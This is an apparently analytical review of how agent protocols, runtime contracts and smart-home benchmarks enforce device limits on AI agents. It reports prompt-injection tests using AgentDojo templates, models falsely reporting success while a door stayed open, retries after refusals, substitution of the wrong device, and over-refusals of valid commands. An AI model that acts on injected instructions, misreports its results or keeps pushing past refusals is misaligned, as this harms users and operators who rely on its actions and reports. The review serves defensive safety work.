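A dry run has the same layout as a call, but its kind is `81`, and the device must answer without side effects. In the project's stepper motor example, the device replies that the motor would move from position 1234 to 2700. Because the kind is in the header, a device that doesn't support dry runs can refuse the message. If an extra argument marked the dry run instead, the device might overlook it and move. The Bridge can't verify that the motor stayed still, so the guarantee depends on the firmware. In a dry run for the heating block, the firmware could also read the lid and predict a refusal, but it would have to check the lid again for the real command.

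DCP has no step in which a person confirms a command. The closest thing is the capability token, a signed, expiring list of permissions that the Bridge verifies on every call. In the door lock example, the agent's session can normally only read the lock's state. It may be allowed to dry-run the unlock command, but actually unlocking the door requires the `lock.admin` permission, which an operator issues separately for five minutes. Tokens don't limit parameter values or the number of calls, so the agent could unlock the door repeatedly until the token expires.

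### Fitting the protocol on a small chip

The developers justify a new protocol partly by its low memory use. A command to set a lamp to 50% takes 19 bytes in DCP and about 180 in MCP's JSON format, by the project's own count. On the ESP32, a popular microcontroller, the DCP code adds 27.6 KB of program storage and 0.6 KB of working memory. The developers had aimed for under 16 KB of storage but exceeded that after adding signature checks. They compare the 0.6 KB with 74 KB for IoT-MCP, an earlier project that brought MCP to small devices, but the DCP figure counts only fixed memory, while the IoT-MCP figure is peak use.

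The developers' claim that MCP doesn't reach microcontrollers is too strong for the ESP32. Espressif, which makes the chip, offers an MCP server for it, documented in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, with an example that controls brightness and volume over HTTP. The claim is more plausible for chips with less memory or no network connection, but the developers have run DCP on only two boards, both from the ESP32 family, and have only compiled the code for five other chips.

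In 1,000 timed calls, the median round trip between computer and board took 15.60 milliseconds, compared with 15.59 for comparable IoT-MCP-style firmware with no checks. The range and permission checks therefore added no noticeable time, but the shorter messages didn't save any. Neither figure includes the model's response time.

### 675 calls from five models

Some of the project's tests use prepared commands. The developers ran thirteen exchanges on each board, including an out-of-range value and an unknown intent, and all thirteen passed. These tests show that the code works, but not what models attempt.

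The developers gave adversarial prompts to five models: DeepSeek V3, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM-4-32B and MiniMax M2.5. They excluded a sixth, smaller Qwen model because it produced no usable tool calls. The prompts fell into six categories. For prompt injection, in which text is planted in a model's input to take over its behaviour, the developers used seven attack templates from AgentDojo, an independent benchmark. They wrote the prompts for the other five categories themselves, covering areas such as numeric ranges, fixed command names and permissions. The models produced 675 tool calls, and the developers determined which ones each protocol would reject.

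| Protocol | Calls beyond the session's permissions | Calls under prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| DCP | 100% rejected | 78% rejected |
| MCP without added checks, and IoT-MCP | 0% | About 1% |
| OpenAPI 3, a format for describing web interfaces | Same as DCP | Same as DCP |

The developers also give injection figures of 50% for DCP and 5% for the MCP systems, which are inconsistent with their other figures and are perhaps left over from an earlier run.

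All of DCP's rejections happen in the Bridge, before any message reaches a device. The 100% rejection rate follows from the design, since the Bridge refuses every call that lacks the required permission. The injection result is more informative because many injected calls got through. If planted text leads a model to set the block to 90 °C when the user wanted 60 °C, the call has the right type, a value within range and the required permission, so the Bridge cannot detect the error from the manifest.

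Even 78% may be too high, because the developers scored the calls after fixing a gap that the test had exposed. The fix added limits to the Bridge on the length and pattern of text parameters. New attacks, written without that gap in mind, might get through more often.

The study also can't show how often models attempt violations, because the developers left out prompts that produced no call. A model that ignored nine hostile prompts out of ten could get the same score as one that obeyed them all. The percentages only roughly estimate how well the checks work once a model has made a call, because some calls may have been harmless ones in which the model ignored the attack. The developers left testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for later work. Better models might attempt fewer violations, but the Bridge would treat any given call the same way.

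The comparison with MCP is the weakest part because the baseline measures MCP with the limits missing or ignored. MCP's input schemas can state the same ranges and text patterns, and MCP has required servers to validate inputs and control access since its 2024 version. A server that forwards 120 to a block with a declared maximum of 95 is breaking MCP's rules. Such servers exist, and the developers found that IoT-MCP's reference code for devices checks neither ranges nor permissions.

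OpenAPI is a fairer comparison, and DCP did no better than OpenAPI in any category. The developers treat OpenAPI as a theoretical upper bound because its software wouldn't fit on a microcontroller. But DCP's own checks run in the Bridge, and an OpenAPI or MCP validator could run on the same computer. The study is good evidence for writing limits down and checking them, but it gives little reason to prefer DCP's schema.

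### Whether Thing Descriptions leave the schema unused

The developers criticise projects like the Bologna drone swarm, which used MCP and Thing Descriptions unchanged and added safety in runtime code. They think the protocol's schema is the most natural place for safety, and that these projects leave it unused.

This is mostly wrong about vocabulary, since a Thing Description already has ranges, units and permission scopes, and DCP's developers plan a converter from Thing Descriptions to DCP manifests. DCP's main addition is dry runs. The stronger point is about who must enforce a range. W3C makes this the job of the program using the device, which here means the agent's side, while DCP requires the Bridge or the device to do it. A laboratory with a conforming Bridge can therefore expect it to check the limit of 95, whichever agent connects. However, the project's shared test messages for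 new implementations cover message encoding, so a new Bridge could pass all of them and still forward a target of 120.

The W3C standard has a rule for combining limits from different authors, which DCP lacks. A Thing Model is a template for a class of devices, and a model that extends another may narrow the original's ranges but shouldn't widen them. If a manufacturer published a range of 4 to 95 °C, a laboratory with a delicate enzyme could lower the maximum to 55 °C but shouldn't raise it to 120 °C. One of the standard's own examples breaks the rule by raising a lamp's maximum from 100 to 200, which is an argument for enforcing limits, as DCP requires.

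Neither schema would have prevented the collisions or the wrong irrigation decisions in the drone study. Those depended on several drones or sensors at once, while a DCP manifest describes only one device. The developers accept that DCP also needs runtime monitors to catch calls that are formally valid but harmful.

### HACP, a draft with risk levels

*HACP* (Sun, 2026) proposes a different way to encode permission, for larger boards that run an operating system. The Hardware Agent Capability Protocol is an individual Internet-Draft, due to expire on 2 November 2026, and it includes no test with models. Each tool has a JSON Schema for its arguments and a risk level from 0 (reading only) to 3 (irreversible, destructive or safety-critical). A server must refuse any tool above the session's maximum, which is 2 by default. This suits the firmware rule better than leaving the tool out, because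 an update at level 3 stays visible in the list and the server can state the reason when it refuses. It doesn't help with the lid, because each tool has only one level, so heating to 50 °C and to 95 °C count as equally risky. An agent submits a whole plan, and the server validates every step before running any of them, so one target of 120 stops the whole plan, whereas the looping script in the MHS example would have reached 90 °C first. The draft also requires an audit log, but only for plans that the server accepts. A server could follow the draft and keep no record of the plan with 120 in it, so its log would not reliably show what agents attempt.

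## Huawei's device capability contracts: permission that depends on state and evidence

A checker that tests only the heating block's range will accept a target of 80 °C, but the call can still be wrong when the agent makes it. The lid may be open. The previous command may have timed out, leaving it unclear whether the block is already heating. Or the block may have already reached 80 °C, and the agent is repeating a finished step. The foam in Genentech's pilot came from repeated commands that were each valid.

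Checking such calls requires knowing the device's current state and what earlier commands achieved. Li and colleagues built ADF-EA (Agent Device Foundation–Execution Assurance, September 2026) to track both. It sits between the agent and the devices, above MCP, command lines and other interfaces, and controls which requests go through. It uses a document called a Device Capability Contract for each thing a device can do.

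### The four parts of a contract

A contract for a capability *c* has four parts:

$$C_c = (\mathcal{I}_c, \mathcal{E}_c, \mathcal{V}_c, \mathcal{R}_c).$$

- The invocation conditions $\mathcal{I}_c$ state what must be true before the agent may use the capability, including the permitted arguments and the state of the device.
- The intended effects $\mathcal{E}_c$ state what the action should bring about, such as an open door.
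- The evidence requirements $\mathcal{V}_c$ state which observations count as proof of the effect. They can specify the source, the maximum age and the number of readings.
- The interruption rules $\mathcal{R}_c$ state what may happen when something goes wrong, such as another reading, a retry, a switch to another device or a stop.

Thing Descriptions and DCP manifests cover some of the first part but very little of the rest, apart from flags that mark an action as safe to repeat. In ADF-EA, a device's acknowledgement never counts as evidence of an effect, so "OK" from the heating block means only that the command arrived.

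The agent plans from one view of the contract, and the runtime, the software that authorises the agent's commands, uses another view of the same contract. But in an MCP server, the sentence about the lid and the code that checks the lid are written separately, so a developer can change one and forget to update the other.

### A contract for the heating block

This contract covers heating above 40 °C. The layout is simplified and the field names are invented.

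```yaml
capability: heat_above_40
subject: heating-block-01
invocation:
  target_celsius: { greater_than: 40, at_most: 95 }
  requires: [ lid == closed ]
effects:
  - id: at_target
    state: block temperature within 1 °C of the target
evidence:
  - for: at_target
    source: a temperature probe separate from the heater
    readings: 3
    max_age_seconds: 20
interruption:
  evidence_missing: read again, up to 4 times
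  effect_absent: retry once
  device_unavailable: stop
```

The evidence figures are based on a simulated heater in the paper. For a target of 80 °C, that example requires three consecutive readings between 79 and 81 °C, one second apart and no more than 20 seconds old, from a sensor that isn't part of the heater.

A second capability, `heat_up_to_40`, would accept targets from 4 to 40 °C and have no lid condition. Each condition in the published format compares one value with another, so two capabilities are the simplest way to write a rule that applies only above 40 °C.

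The runtime now checks the lid rule against an observation of the lid. In the JSON Schema version, the model supplied the lid's status as an argument and could get it wrong. This check still runs only when the agent requests something, so the block itself has to switch off the heater if the lid opens during heating. The format doesn't help with the firmware rule, because a contract describes a capability the agent may use. The laboratory would again leave the firmware update out.

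Evidence can also fail for reasons unrelated to the heater. Three good readings from the wrong sample, for example, neither satisfy the requirement nor show that the right sample is cold. Li and colleagues fed the verifier 20 prepared sets of readings. It confirmed the heating at once in eight cases and after further readings in five. In six others it did not confirm the heating, for example because readings were missing or contradicted one another. None of these six counted as proof that heating had failed, so none could justify heating again. Li and colleagues did not evaluate the last set because it needed a field that the implementation lacked.

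### When the agent may repeat a command

The paper's main example is a household task in which an agent picks up an object, opens a cabinet, puts the object inside and closes the cabinet. If the agent requests one of these actions a second time, ADF-EA's response depends on what happened the first time and on the current sensor readings.

| Situation | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent "open", and a valid reading shows that the door stayed closed | Open | Allowed as a retry, if the contract permits one and the allowance isn't used up |
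| The door opened, a reading confirmed it, and the door has since closed | Open | Allowed as a repair, because the next step needs an open door |
| The agent sent "put", and there is no evidence either way | Put | Refused; the agent may look again or stop |
| The door opened and is still open | Open | Refused as redundant |

The two permitted cases send the same command to the same door, but ADF-EA counts them differently. A retry counts against both the retry limit and the physical command limit. A repair counts only against the physical command limit, because the first attempt succeeded. The agent can't regain retries by rewriting the plan, switching to another device or renaming the action.

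A repair also needs a current reading that the door is closed. An expired "open" reading is not enough, because the door may still be open. While the outcome of an earlier attempt is unknown, the agent can't bypass the retry rules by presenting its next request as a repair.

A controller that refuses to act when an outcome is unknown can leave a task unfinished, and Li and colleagues prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. For example, a controller might send a command to dispense 50 microlitres and never receive a reply, with every available reading the same whether or not the liquid is in the well. Ideally, the controller should never report success falsely, never dispense twice, and always finish the task eventually.

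If the well is empty, the controller can finish only by sending a second command. But it has the same information when the well is full, so it would send the second command then too and dispense twice. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a controller certain to resend in one case is certain to resend in the other. It has to give up one of the three goals, and ADF-EA gives up finishing.

The paper presents this as a case of an old problem with remote calls between computers. The practical remedy is to change the equipment. A balance under the plate would show whether a well was full or empty, and a pipette that recognised a repeated command by its identifier could ignore the duplicate.

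### ToolGate's preconditions and postconditions

Conditions before and after an operation are much older than AI agents. Hoare logic, from 1969, uses them to prove that programs are correct. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, apply the idea to tool calls and write each tool's contract as

$$\{P_t\}\; t\; \{Q_t\},$$

where $P_t$ is the precondition of tool *t* and $Q_t$ its postcondition. ToolGate keeps a record of facts it trusts. It considers a tool only if those facts satisfy the precondition, and it adds the tool's result to the record only if the result satisfies the postcondition. Otherwise it discards the result and tries another tool. In one of the paper's examples, a weather service returns a temperature and "sunny" but no humidity, so ToolGate drops the answer and calls a different service.

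On MCP-Universe, a set of tasks that use real MCP servers, ToolGate stopped 17.6% of all tool calls before execution and rejected the results of another 11.8%, for a total of 29.4%. Invented values, such as identifiers of files that don't exist, accounted for 8.4%. Only 4.1% of calls lacked a required earlier step, such as getting permission before changing a file. This is one of the few published estimates of how often models attempt something that the current state rules out. It comes from software tasks, combines all the models, and depends on how strict the contracts were, so it's a weak guide to how often an agent would make a similar error with a physical device, such as heating a block with its lid open.

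ToolGate discards a result that fails its postcondition. This suits tools that look things up, because discarding a weather report has no consequences, but a device has already acted by the time the postcondition fails. ToolGate's prompt also encourages the model to keep looking for alternatives when a tool fails. If a pipette dispensed the liquid but the confirming reading is missing, trying a second pipette could double the dose. ADF-EA keeps the unresolved outcome on record and can use it to block later commands, which is its main addition to preconditions and postconditions.

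### Seventeen scripted conditions

Li and colleagues used a simple simulated device to compare ADF-EA with ToolGate, Verified Tool Calls (which checks whether an action worked before retrying it) and "Direct" (which forwards every request). The test had 17 conditions with different faults, such as stale readings, readings from the wrong object, an ambiguous reply or a prerequisite that stopped being true. It used no language model. Each method received the same prepared requests, so the test measures how the software handles requests, not how often models make them.

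The researchers designated 14 conditions for completion. In the other three, the right response to the prepared requests was to stop.

| | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with adequate evidence (of 14) | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Completed this way without breaking a rule earlier (of 14) | 14 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Commands carried out that broke a rule (all 17) | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
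| Stopped safely (of 3) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Direct, which forwards everything, reached the physical goal in 13 of the 14 conditions. Its errors were mostly in the steps it took to get there, and ten of its 14 violations were improper repetitions. None of the four methods blocked a legitimate command.

The comparison favours ADF-EA in several ways. Its designers chose the faults, and many of these test things the other methods were not built to do, such as carrying an unresolved outcome from one request to the next. The researchers also wrote their own versions of ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls from the published algorithms instead of running the original software. In their set-up, ToolGate had only one candidate tool per request, so it had nothing to fall back on when a postcondition failed. This probably explains much of why it stopped unnecessarily in five of the 14 conditions. ADF-EA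 had an added component that could supply a permitted retry when the prepared requests didn't contain one. The zeros show that the implementation follows its own rules, but they are weaker evidence of how far it would beat a well-adapted rival.

For a second test, the researchers froze the contracts and the code, then defined six new combinations of the same actions, with no faults. The other three methods completed all six, but ADF-EA completed only five. In the one it failed, a condition had to stay false while the agent worked on something else. The condition was false from the start, but ADF-EA looked for an action that would make it false, found none and failed before the first command. Software that requires a justification for every step can also refuse a feasible task when someone has translated the task badly.

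### Three repairs and three dead ends

The household tests used AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, and a DeepSeek model chose each action. The agent had to put either toilet paper or a soap bottle in a cabinet, or a credit card in a box, and leave the container closed.

In the first set of runs, the researchers closed the container after the agent had opened it and ADF-EA had confirmed that it was open. ADF-EA blocked the premature attempts to put the object inside and let the agent reopen the container. All three tasks succeeded, with one repair each.

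In the second set of three runs, the object went into the container each time, but the evidence confirming this never arrived. ADF-EA blocked a total of four attempts to repeat the action. It also did not permit the agents to close the container, because closing required a confirmed placement. All three agents eventually stopped without claiming success, leaving the object inside and the door open.

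These six runs had no comparison group, so they don't show that the repairs needed ADF-EA. A capable model that sees a closed cabinet may well reopen it without ADF-EA. Three tasks went unfinished because of caution about unknown outcomes, and one reliable sensor could have prevented this.

### The 50 calls to unavailable devices

The largest test with live agents ran the same DeepSeek model in five agent frameworks, the software that manages the loop between a model and its tools. The frameworks were OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Microsoft Agent Framework and smolagents. Each ran 15 household tasks with and without ADF-EA, for a total of 150 runs. In five tasks, an action failed the first time and could be retried once. In another five, some evidence was outdated, but the agent could refresh it. In the last five, the device or program needed to carry out a later step (the provider)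 became unavailable, and the rules allowed no substitute.

Agents using ADF-EA and agents that called the devices directly both completed all 50 runs in which completion was permitted. In the runs that had to stop, the direct agents made 50 calls to unavailable providers, ten in each framework, while ADF-EA let none through. ADF-EA also rejected none of the 197 legitimate requests it received.

Whether those 50 calls violated a declared limit depends on what the agents knew. Both groups received the task, the public state of the simulated room, feedback on effects and evidence, and the same recovery policy. If the provider was available, the policy allowed one retry after evidence that an action had had no effect; it prohibited substitutes. But the paper includes no prompt and mentions no availability field in the state the agents received, so it doesn't establish that they could tell when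 a provider was unavailable and the policy ruled out a retry.

The pattern of calls suggests that the agents couldn't distinguish a temporary failure from an unavailable provider. The 50 calls came from 25 runs, and the paper's retry counts imply that half were first attempts and half were retries, so on average an agent tried once, retried once and stopped. In the tasks where an action failed the first time, the same sequence was allowed and led to success. An agent that couldn't tell the two situations apart would behave this way even while doing its best to follow the policy.

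The 25 first attempts are therefore best explained by the model not knowing that the provider was unavailable. The 25 retries would show disregard only if the first failure made this clear, which the paper doesn't report. So although the 50 calls are good evidence that ADF-EA blocks what it should, they are poor evidence that models ignore declared limits. Marking the provider "unavailable" in the agent's view of the device might have prevented many of the calls without any contract. They are also not independent observations, because the same model faced the same five tasks at temperature zero in every framework.

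A smaller experiment in the paper gives better evidence of whether agents keep trying after a refusal. An agent using either DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3 had to turn off a light, close a door and lock it. Only the ADF-EA runs told the agent when a capability was unavailable, so the eight calls that GLM made to an unavailable lock without ADF-EA are again weak evidence. With ADF-EA, the lock was unavailable or the door was jammed in six valid GLM runs. In each, ADF-EA rejected ten proposals before the model gave up. The paper doesn't list those proposals, so some may have been reasonable alternatives. Still, the model clearly kept trying after a refusal, although no violations were executed.

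The same experiment shows why the evidence requirements matter. Without ADF-EA, each model reported success in six of its 18 runs although the door was still open.

### What the guarantees assume, and who writes the contracts

Li and colleagues prove two theorems about the rules. If ADF-EA accepts a task as complete, the task really is complete. And if it allows a repeated physical action of the kind covered, that action is either a permitted retry or a necessary repair. Both results depend on assumptions that a laboratory would have to make true:

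- The contracts describe the device and the task correctly.
- Any evidence that ADF-EA accepts is true, and ADF-EA stops using evidence once it is out of date.
- Every relevant command goes through ADF-EA.

The first theorem also assumes that the listed goals together make up the task the user wanted. The proofs cover the abstract rules, not every path through the Python code that implements them. The repair procedure handles only tasks whose steps run one after another.

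All the experiments ran in simulation, where the evidence is usually the simulator's record of the room. A real lid sensor can stick, and the lid can open between the reading and the command. An agent that can write to the heating block's serial port violates the third assumption, just as it could bypass an MHS driver or DCP's Bridge.

One of the paper's tests shows what happens when a contract is incomplete. The researchers gave ADF-EA eight plans that were correct except that they targeted the wrong object. It accepted all eight, because nobody had supplied the information linking a task to a particular object. Once they added it, ADF-EA rejected all 26 such plans and accepted all 26 valid ones, with no change to its core code. If a laboratory forgot the lid condition, its contract would likewise look complete, and the omission would have no effect until someone left the lid open.

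People wrote the contracts in these experiments by hand. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates a related job by having a language model turn an ontology into MCP tools with built-in checks. An ontology formally describes a field's concepts, the relations between them and the values they may take. Agents then use the tools to extract records from chemistry papers. The tools control what goes into a database and don't operate equipment, so a mistake produces a bad record rather than physical harm such as an overheated sample.

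In one example, a paper describes heating a mixture to "120 C". The agent passes "C" to the tool as the unit, and the tool rejects it and lists the permitted values, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The agent then succeeds with "degree Celsius". With the same kind of check, the heating block could catch a Fahrenheit value, as long as the model labelled it as Fahrenheit.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers about the synthesis of metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-shaped molecules. They measured the extracted synthesis steps with the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found. The score fell from 0.843 to 0.572 when they switched off the feedback on broken constraints. They removed the checks along with the messages, so the result doesn't separate the effect of explaining errors from the effect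 of refusing bad records. It does suggest that a refusal with a reason helps an agent produce something valid.

Generating the tools and prompts cost only $5.70 in model fees. The system turns an ontology's formal rules, such as the permitted units, into checks in code, but it turns comments in ordinary language into guidance for the model. A laboratory that compiled its own equipment rules this way would therefore get a check on the lid only if somebody had already written the lid rule formally. If the rule was in a comment, it would again become a sentence in a prompt.

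## Smart-home benchmarks: requests the devices cannot carry out

Most of the limits discussed so far rule out things a device could physically do. People at home also ask for things their devices can't do at all, such as turning on an air conditioner the bedroom doesn't have, setting a lamp to a colour it can't produce, or setting its brightness to 150%. To handle such a request properly, an agent only has to notice that the description doesn't offer what the user wants and say so, rather than obey a prohibition.

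Researchers use simulated homes to test how agents handle requests the devices cannot carry out, because a simulator can check every call against the full list of devices and an agent's mistakes don't affect real appliances.

### How HomeEnv describes and checks a device

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, runs on a simulator called HomeEnv. HomeEnv gives each device attributes, which hold its state, and services, which change it. They correspond roughly to the properties and actions of a Thing Description. One of an air conditioner's services sets its target temperature. In condensed form, it contains the following:

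| Part of the service | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `set_target_temperature` |
| Argument | `target_temperature`, in degrees Celsius |
| Permitted values | Decimal numbers from 18 to 30, with a precision of 1 |
| Effect | A line of code that stores the new target |

When an agent calls a service, HomeEnv checks that the device has it. It then checks the arguments' names, types, ranges, precision and permitted values, and runs the service's code only if everything passes. A call that sets the target to 35 or names the argument `temperature` returns an error and leaves the air conditioner's setting unchanged.

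The service format has no field for a precondition. If a device must be on before it can do something else, the agent learns this from a sentence in the prompt, much as with the heating block's lid rule.

### What SMH-Bench measures

The benchmark has 1,100 tasks in homes ranging from small flats with a handful of devices to a 31-room house with 135 devices. The agent passes a control task only if the right devices end up in the right state and all the others stay as they were. Another language model judges the agent's text answers and clarifying questions.

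The benchmark tested thirteen models in two settings. In the direct setting, the model receives a full description of the home and writes all its calls at once, with no feedback. In the interactive setting, it starts with a list of rooms and devices, looks up details with tools, and gets the result of each call. The table gives interactive scores for the best model overall and the smallest one.

| Task type | Tasks | Example | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
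|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | 150 | Set the water heater to 45 degrees | 94.0% | 69.3% |
| Several actions | 250 | Dim every light that is above 80% | 84.4% | 45.6% |
| Ambiguous request | 150 | "The room is too dark" | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| Automation | 150 | Turn on the hall light when someone comes in | 64.0% | 21.3% |
| Conversation | 200 | "Turn on the speaker too" | 88.5% | 65.0% |
| Stored preferences | 100 | "Time to sleep" | 86.0% | 57.0% |
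| Question | 100 | How many fans are running? | 88.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 85.2% in the interactive setting and 83.5% in the direct one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 84.1% and 76.7%, respectively, and GPT-5.4 averaged 79.6% and 80.9%. Larger homes were harder, with Gemini's interactive score falling from 90.2% in the simplest homes to 78.6% in the most complex.

### Invalid calls, and what happened after them

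*SMH-Bench* sorts the errors of four models by type. Adding up the types that involve an invalid call gives these counts:

| Model | Direct | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97 | 38 |

Most of these calls were malformed, with problems such as a missing argument, an empty value or a number where the service needed text. Out-of-range values have no category of their own, so any would be among the "other" errors, of which no model had more than five in the interactive setting. Out-of-range values are rare partly because the researchers generated the tasks to stay within what the devices can do, so users in the benchmark don't ask for 35 °C.

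DeepSeek's 97 direct errors include 73 wrong argument names, an error that none of the other three models made. The prompt may have contributed, because its sample call to `set_target_temperature` names the argument `temperature`, while HomeEnv's example schema calls it `target_temperature`. The simulator would reject a call copied from the sample. Gemini's increase from 2 to 68 is harder to explain, although the interactive setting offers more tools to call wrongly, including those for looking up devices and creating automations.

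The counts cover only failed tasks, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents made invalid calls or how often they recovered from them. If an agent corrected an invalid call after reading the error and then finished the task, its mistake isn't counted, even though the interactive prompt includes an instruction to correct rejected calls and try again. Eleven of the thirteen models scored higher on average in the interactive setting. Error feedback may have helped them, as may the chance to look up one device at a time.

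One of the published failures shows why recovery can be hard to define. A user asked an agent to make a water heater start heating. The service required a mode, a quantity of water and a temperature, but the agent supplied only the mode. HomeEnv rejected the call for missing arguments, and the task ended with nothing changed. *SMH-Bench* classes this as a failure to fill in the schema, but the user hadn't mentioned a quantity or a temperature. To get the call accepted, the agent would have had to find suitable values in the home's current settings, ask the user, or make them up, and strict mode would have made it more likely to make them up.

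### HomeBench: asking for what isn't there

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested impossible requests directly. The researchers built 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices, and generated over 170,000 requests. Their software created invalid requests by picking a device missing from the room or a function the device lacked, and GPT-3.5 then put the command into ordinary language.

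The test set has 17,366 requests. Of those that involve one device, 6,187 are valid and 6,765 are invalid. Another 245 are valid requests for several devices, 97 ask for several things that are all impossible, and the remaining 4,072 mix possible and impossible operations.

The prompt lists every device with its current state, value ranges and methods. The model must output `error_input` for anything that doesn't exist. A request counts as a success only if the whole output matches the official answer. The table shows success rates with no examples in the prompt and with four worked examples.

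| Model | Invalid, one device | Invalid, several devices | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.1% → 87.1% | 0.0% → 61.9% | 2.1% → 23.4% |
| o3-mini | 45.4% → 88.4% | 0.0% → 64.0% | 0.2% → 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7% → 84.2% | 0.0% → 66.3% | 1.4% → 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.5% → 35.8% | 1.0% → 6.2% | 0.2% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% → 14.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.5% |

The scoring may explain GPT-4o's 0.0%, which the paper's abstract highlights. The official answer contains one `error_input` for each impossible operation, but the prompt without examples doesn't explain this. A model that refused the whole request with a single `error_input` would always fail, even though it never tried to operate a nonexistent device.

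The F1 score, which gives partial credit, supports this reading. These requests contain 2.3 operations on average. A model that always answered with one `error_input` would have a precision of 1, since everything it wrote was correct, and a recall of 1/2.3, so its score would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2.3}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2.3}} \approx 0.61.$$

GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.55. GPT-4o probably recognised most of these requests as impossible but reported this in the wrong format. When the worked examples showed a list with several refusals, the success rate rose to 61.9%.

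Format also affects the other scores. One of GPT-4o's errors was to put quotation marks around a mode that the official answer left unquoted. It also made real errors, such as trying to operate an air purifier in a storeroom that had none and refusing to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off. About 28% of its errors were wrongful refusals like this last one.

To shorten the prompt, Li, Guo and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which software selects the rooms that seem relevant and leaves out the rest. Scores rose on invalid requests and fell on valid ones. For about three quarters of single-device requests, the selected text contained nothing useful. If the bedroom lamp is missing from the prompt, the model will correctly refuse to turn it purple, but it will also refuse to turn it on. The higher scores on invalid requests therefore don't mean that the model got better at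 recognising them.

After fine-tuning on HomeBench examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher in every category than GPT-4o prompted with examples. It scored above 80% in most categories but below 70% on mixed requests and on valid requests for several devices.

### Results from 2026

Newer models have beaten the 2025 scores. *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) reused HomeBench's homes and had GPT-5 rewrite most of the requests in more casual language. It also cleaned up the official answers, some of which called undefined actions or used out-of-range values, and dropped about 1,300 of the 15,476 test requests because their answers were inconsistent.

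On requests that kept their original wording, Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run at home, scored 78.8% with only a prompt and 99.8% after fine-tuning. The best overall score in 2025 was o3-mini's 74.4%. The comparison isn't exact because the answers were cleaner and the mix of requests was different, but a model trained on HomeBench can now nearly solve it in its original form.

The fine-tuned model's success depends on familiar homes and wording. It scored 89.7% with casual wording included, but 69.8% when Masood and colleagues changed the homes, the names of operations or the layout of the description. Two of these changes directly concern declared limits.

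In one set of 200 requests, the description hid the capability the user needed or left it unknown, so the right answer was always to refuse. The prompted model refused 12.5% of the requests and the fine-tuned model refused 24.5%. Apparently these models treat a light as having the usual capabilities of lights unless the description makes clear that one is missing.

The other set asked for relative changes, such as raising the brightness by 30 points, which is possible from 50% but not from 80%. The prompted model scored 47.5% and the fine-tuned one 47.0%. The design suggests that half of the requests went out of range, though the paper doesn't state this. If so, a model could score about 50% by doing the arithmetic correctly and never refusing.

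Calling tools in a loop doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) reports that SAGE, an earlier smart-home agent, got only 1.77% of HomeBench exactly right, and attributes this to SAGE having no way to stop early when a request is invalid. That can't be the full explanation, because over a third of HomeBench's test requests are entirely valid and SAGE must have failed nearly all of those too.

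### "Set the bedroom light to warm"

Suppose a home has two lamps, described in HomeEnv's terms. The user says "set the bedroom light to warm".

```
bedroom.light
  turn_on(), turn_off()
  set_brightness(brightness: int, 1 to 100)

living_room.light
  turn_on(), turn_off()
  set_brightness(brightness: int, 1 to 100)
  set_color_temperature(color_temperature: int, 2700 to 6500)
```

The bedroom lamp has no colour control, so an agent asked to change its colour could respond in at least four ways. The last two columns show the result for each response under HomeBench's rule and under a check of the home's final state like the one in *SMH-Bench*.

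| Response | Call | Simulator | Match with `error_input` | Final state unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and explain | None | Nothing to check | Pass, if in that format | Pass |
| Invent a parameter | `bedroom.light.set_brightness(35, tone="warm")` | Rejects it | Fail | Pass |
| Substitute another action | `bedroom.light.set_brightness(20)` | Carries it out | Fail | Fail |
| Pick another device | `living_room.light.set_color_temperature(2700)` | Carries it out | Fail | Fail |

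Neither test is enough alone. Under HomeBench's rule, an agent scores zero whether it sends the invented parameter, which does nothing, or changes the colour of the living-room lamp while someone is reading under it. The rule would also fail a polite, accurate explanation that the request cannot be carried out, because the prompt asks for machine instructions only. The state check passes an agent that sends the invented parameter, because the simulator blocks it, even if the agent then falsely tells the user that the bedroom light is now warm.

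Two other benchmarks address this by checking what the agent tells the user. In *SimuHome* (2025), an agent asked for a humidifier in a room without one must check the device list, change nothing and explain that the room has none. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether the agent recognised that a request was impossible and gave the right cause. A quarter of its 1,360 synthetic requests are impossible. When the user named the device aloud, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 81.0% on possible and impossible requests together, close to the human score of 82.1%.

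### Why a rejection doesn't catch the substitute

HomeEnv compares each call with the device's description. If a user asks for something a lamp cannot do and the agent sends `set_brightness(20)` instead, the call matches the description, because the lamp and the service exist and the value is between 1 and 100. The agent would send the same call if the user had asked for a dimmer light, so no test of the call alone can distinguish the two cases. The substitute breaks no declared limit, so a log would show the lamp set to 20% and no attempted violation.

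Masood and colleagues give real examples from three older models in a home with a living-room thermostat but no bedroom air conditioner. Asked to turn on the bedroom air conditioner, Qwen2.5-7B called the missing device, and a simulator would have rejected the call. The 1.5B and 3B versions instead set the living-room thermostat to 24 and 26 °C, and a simulator would have accepted these mistaken commands.

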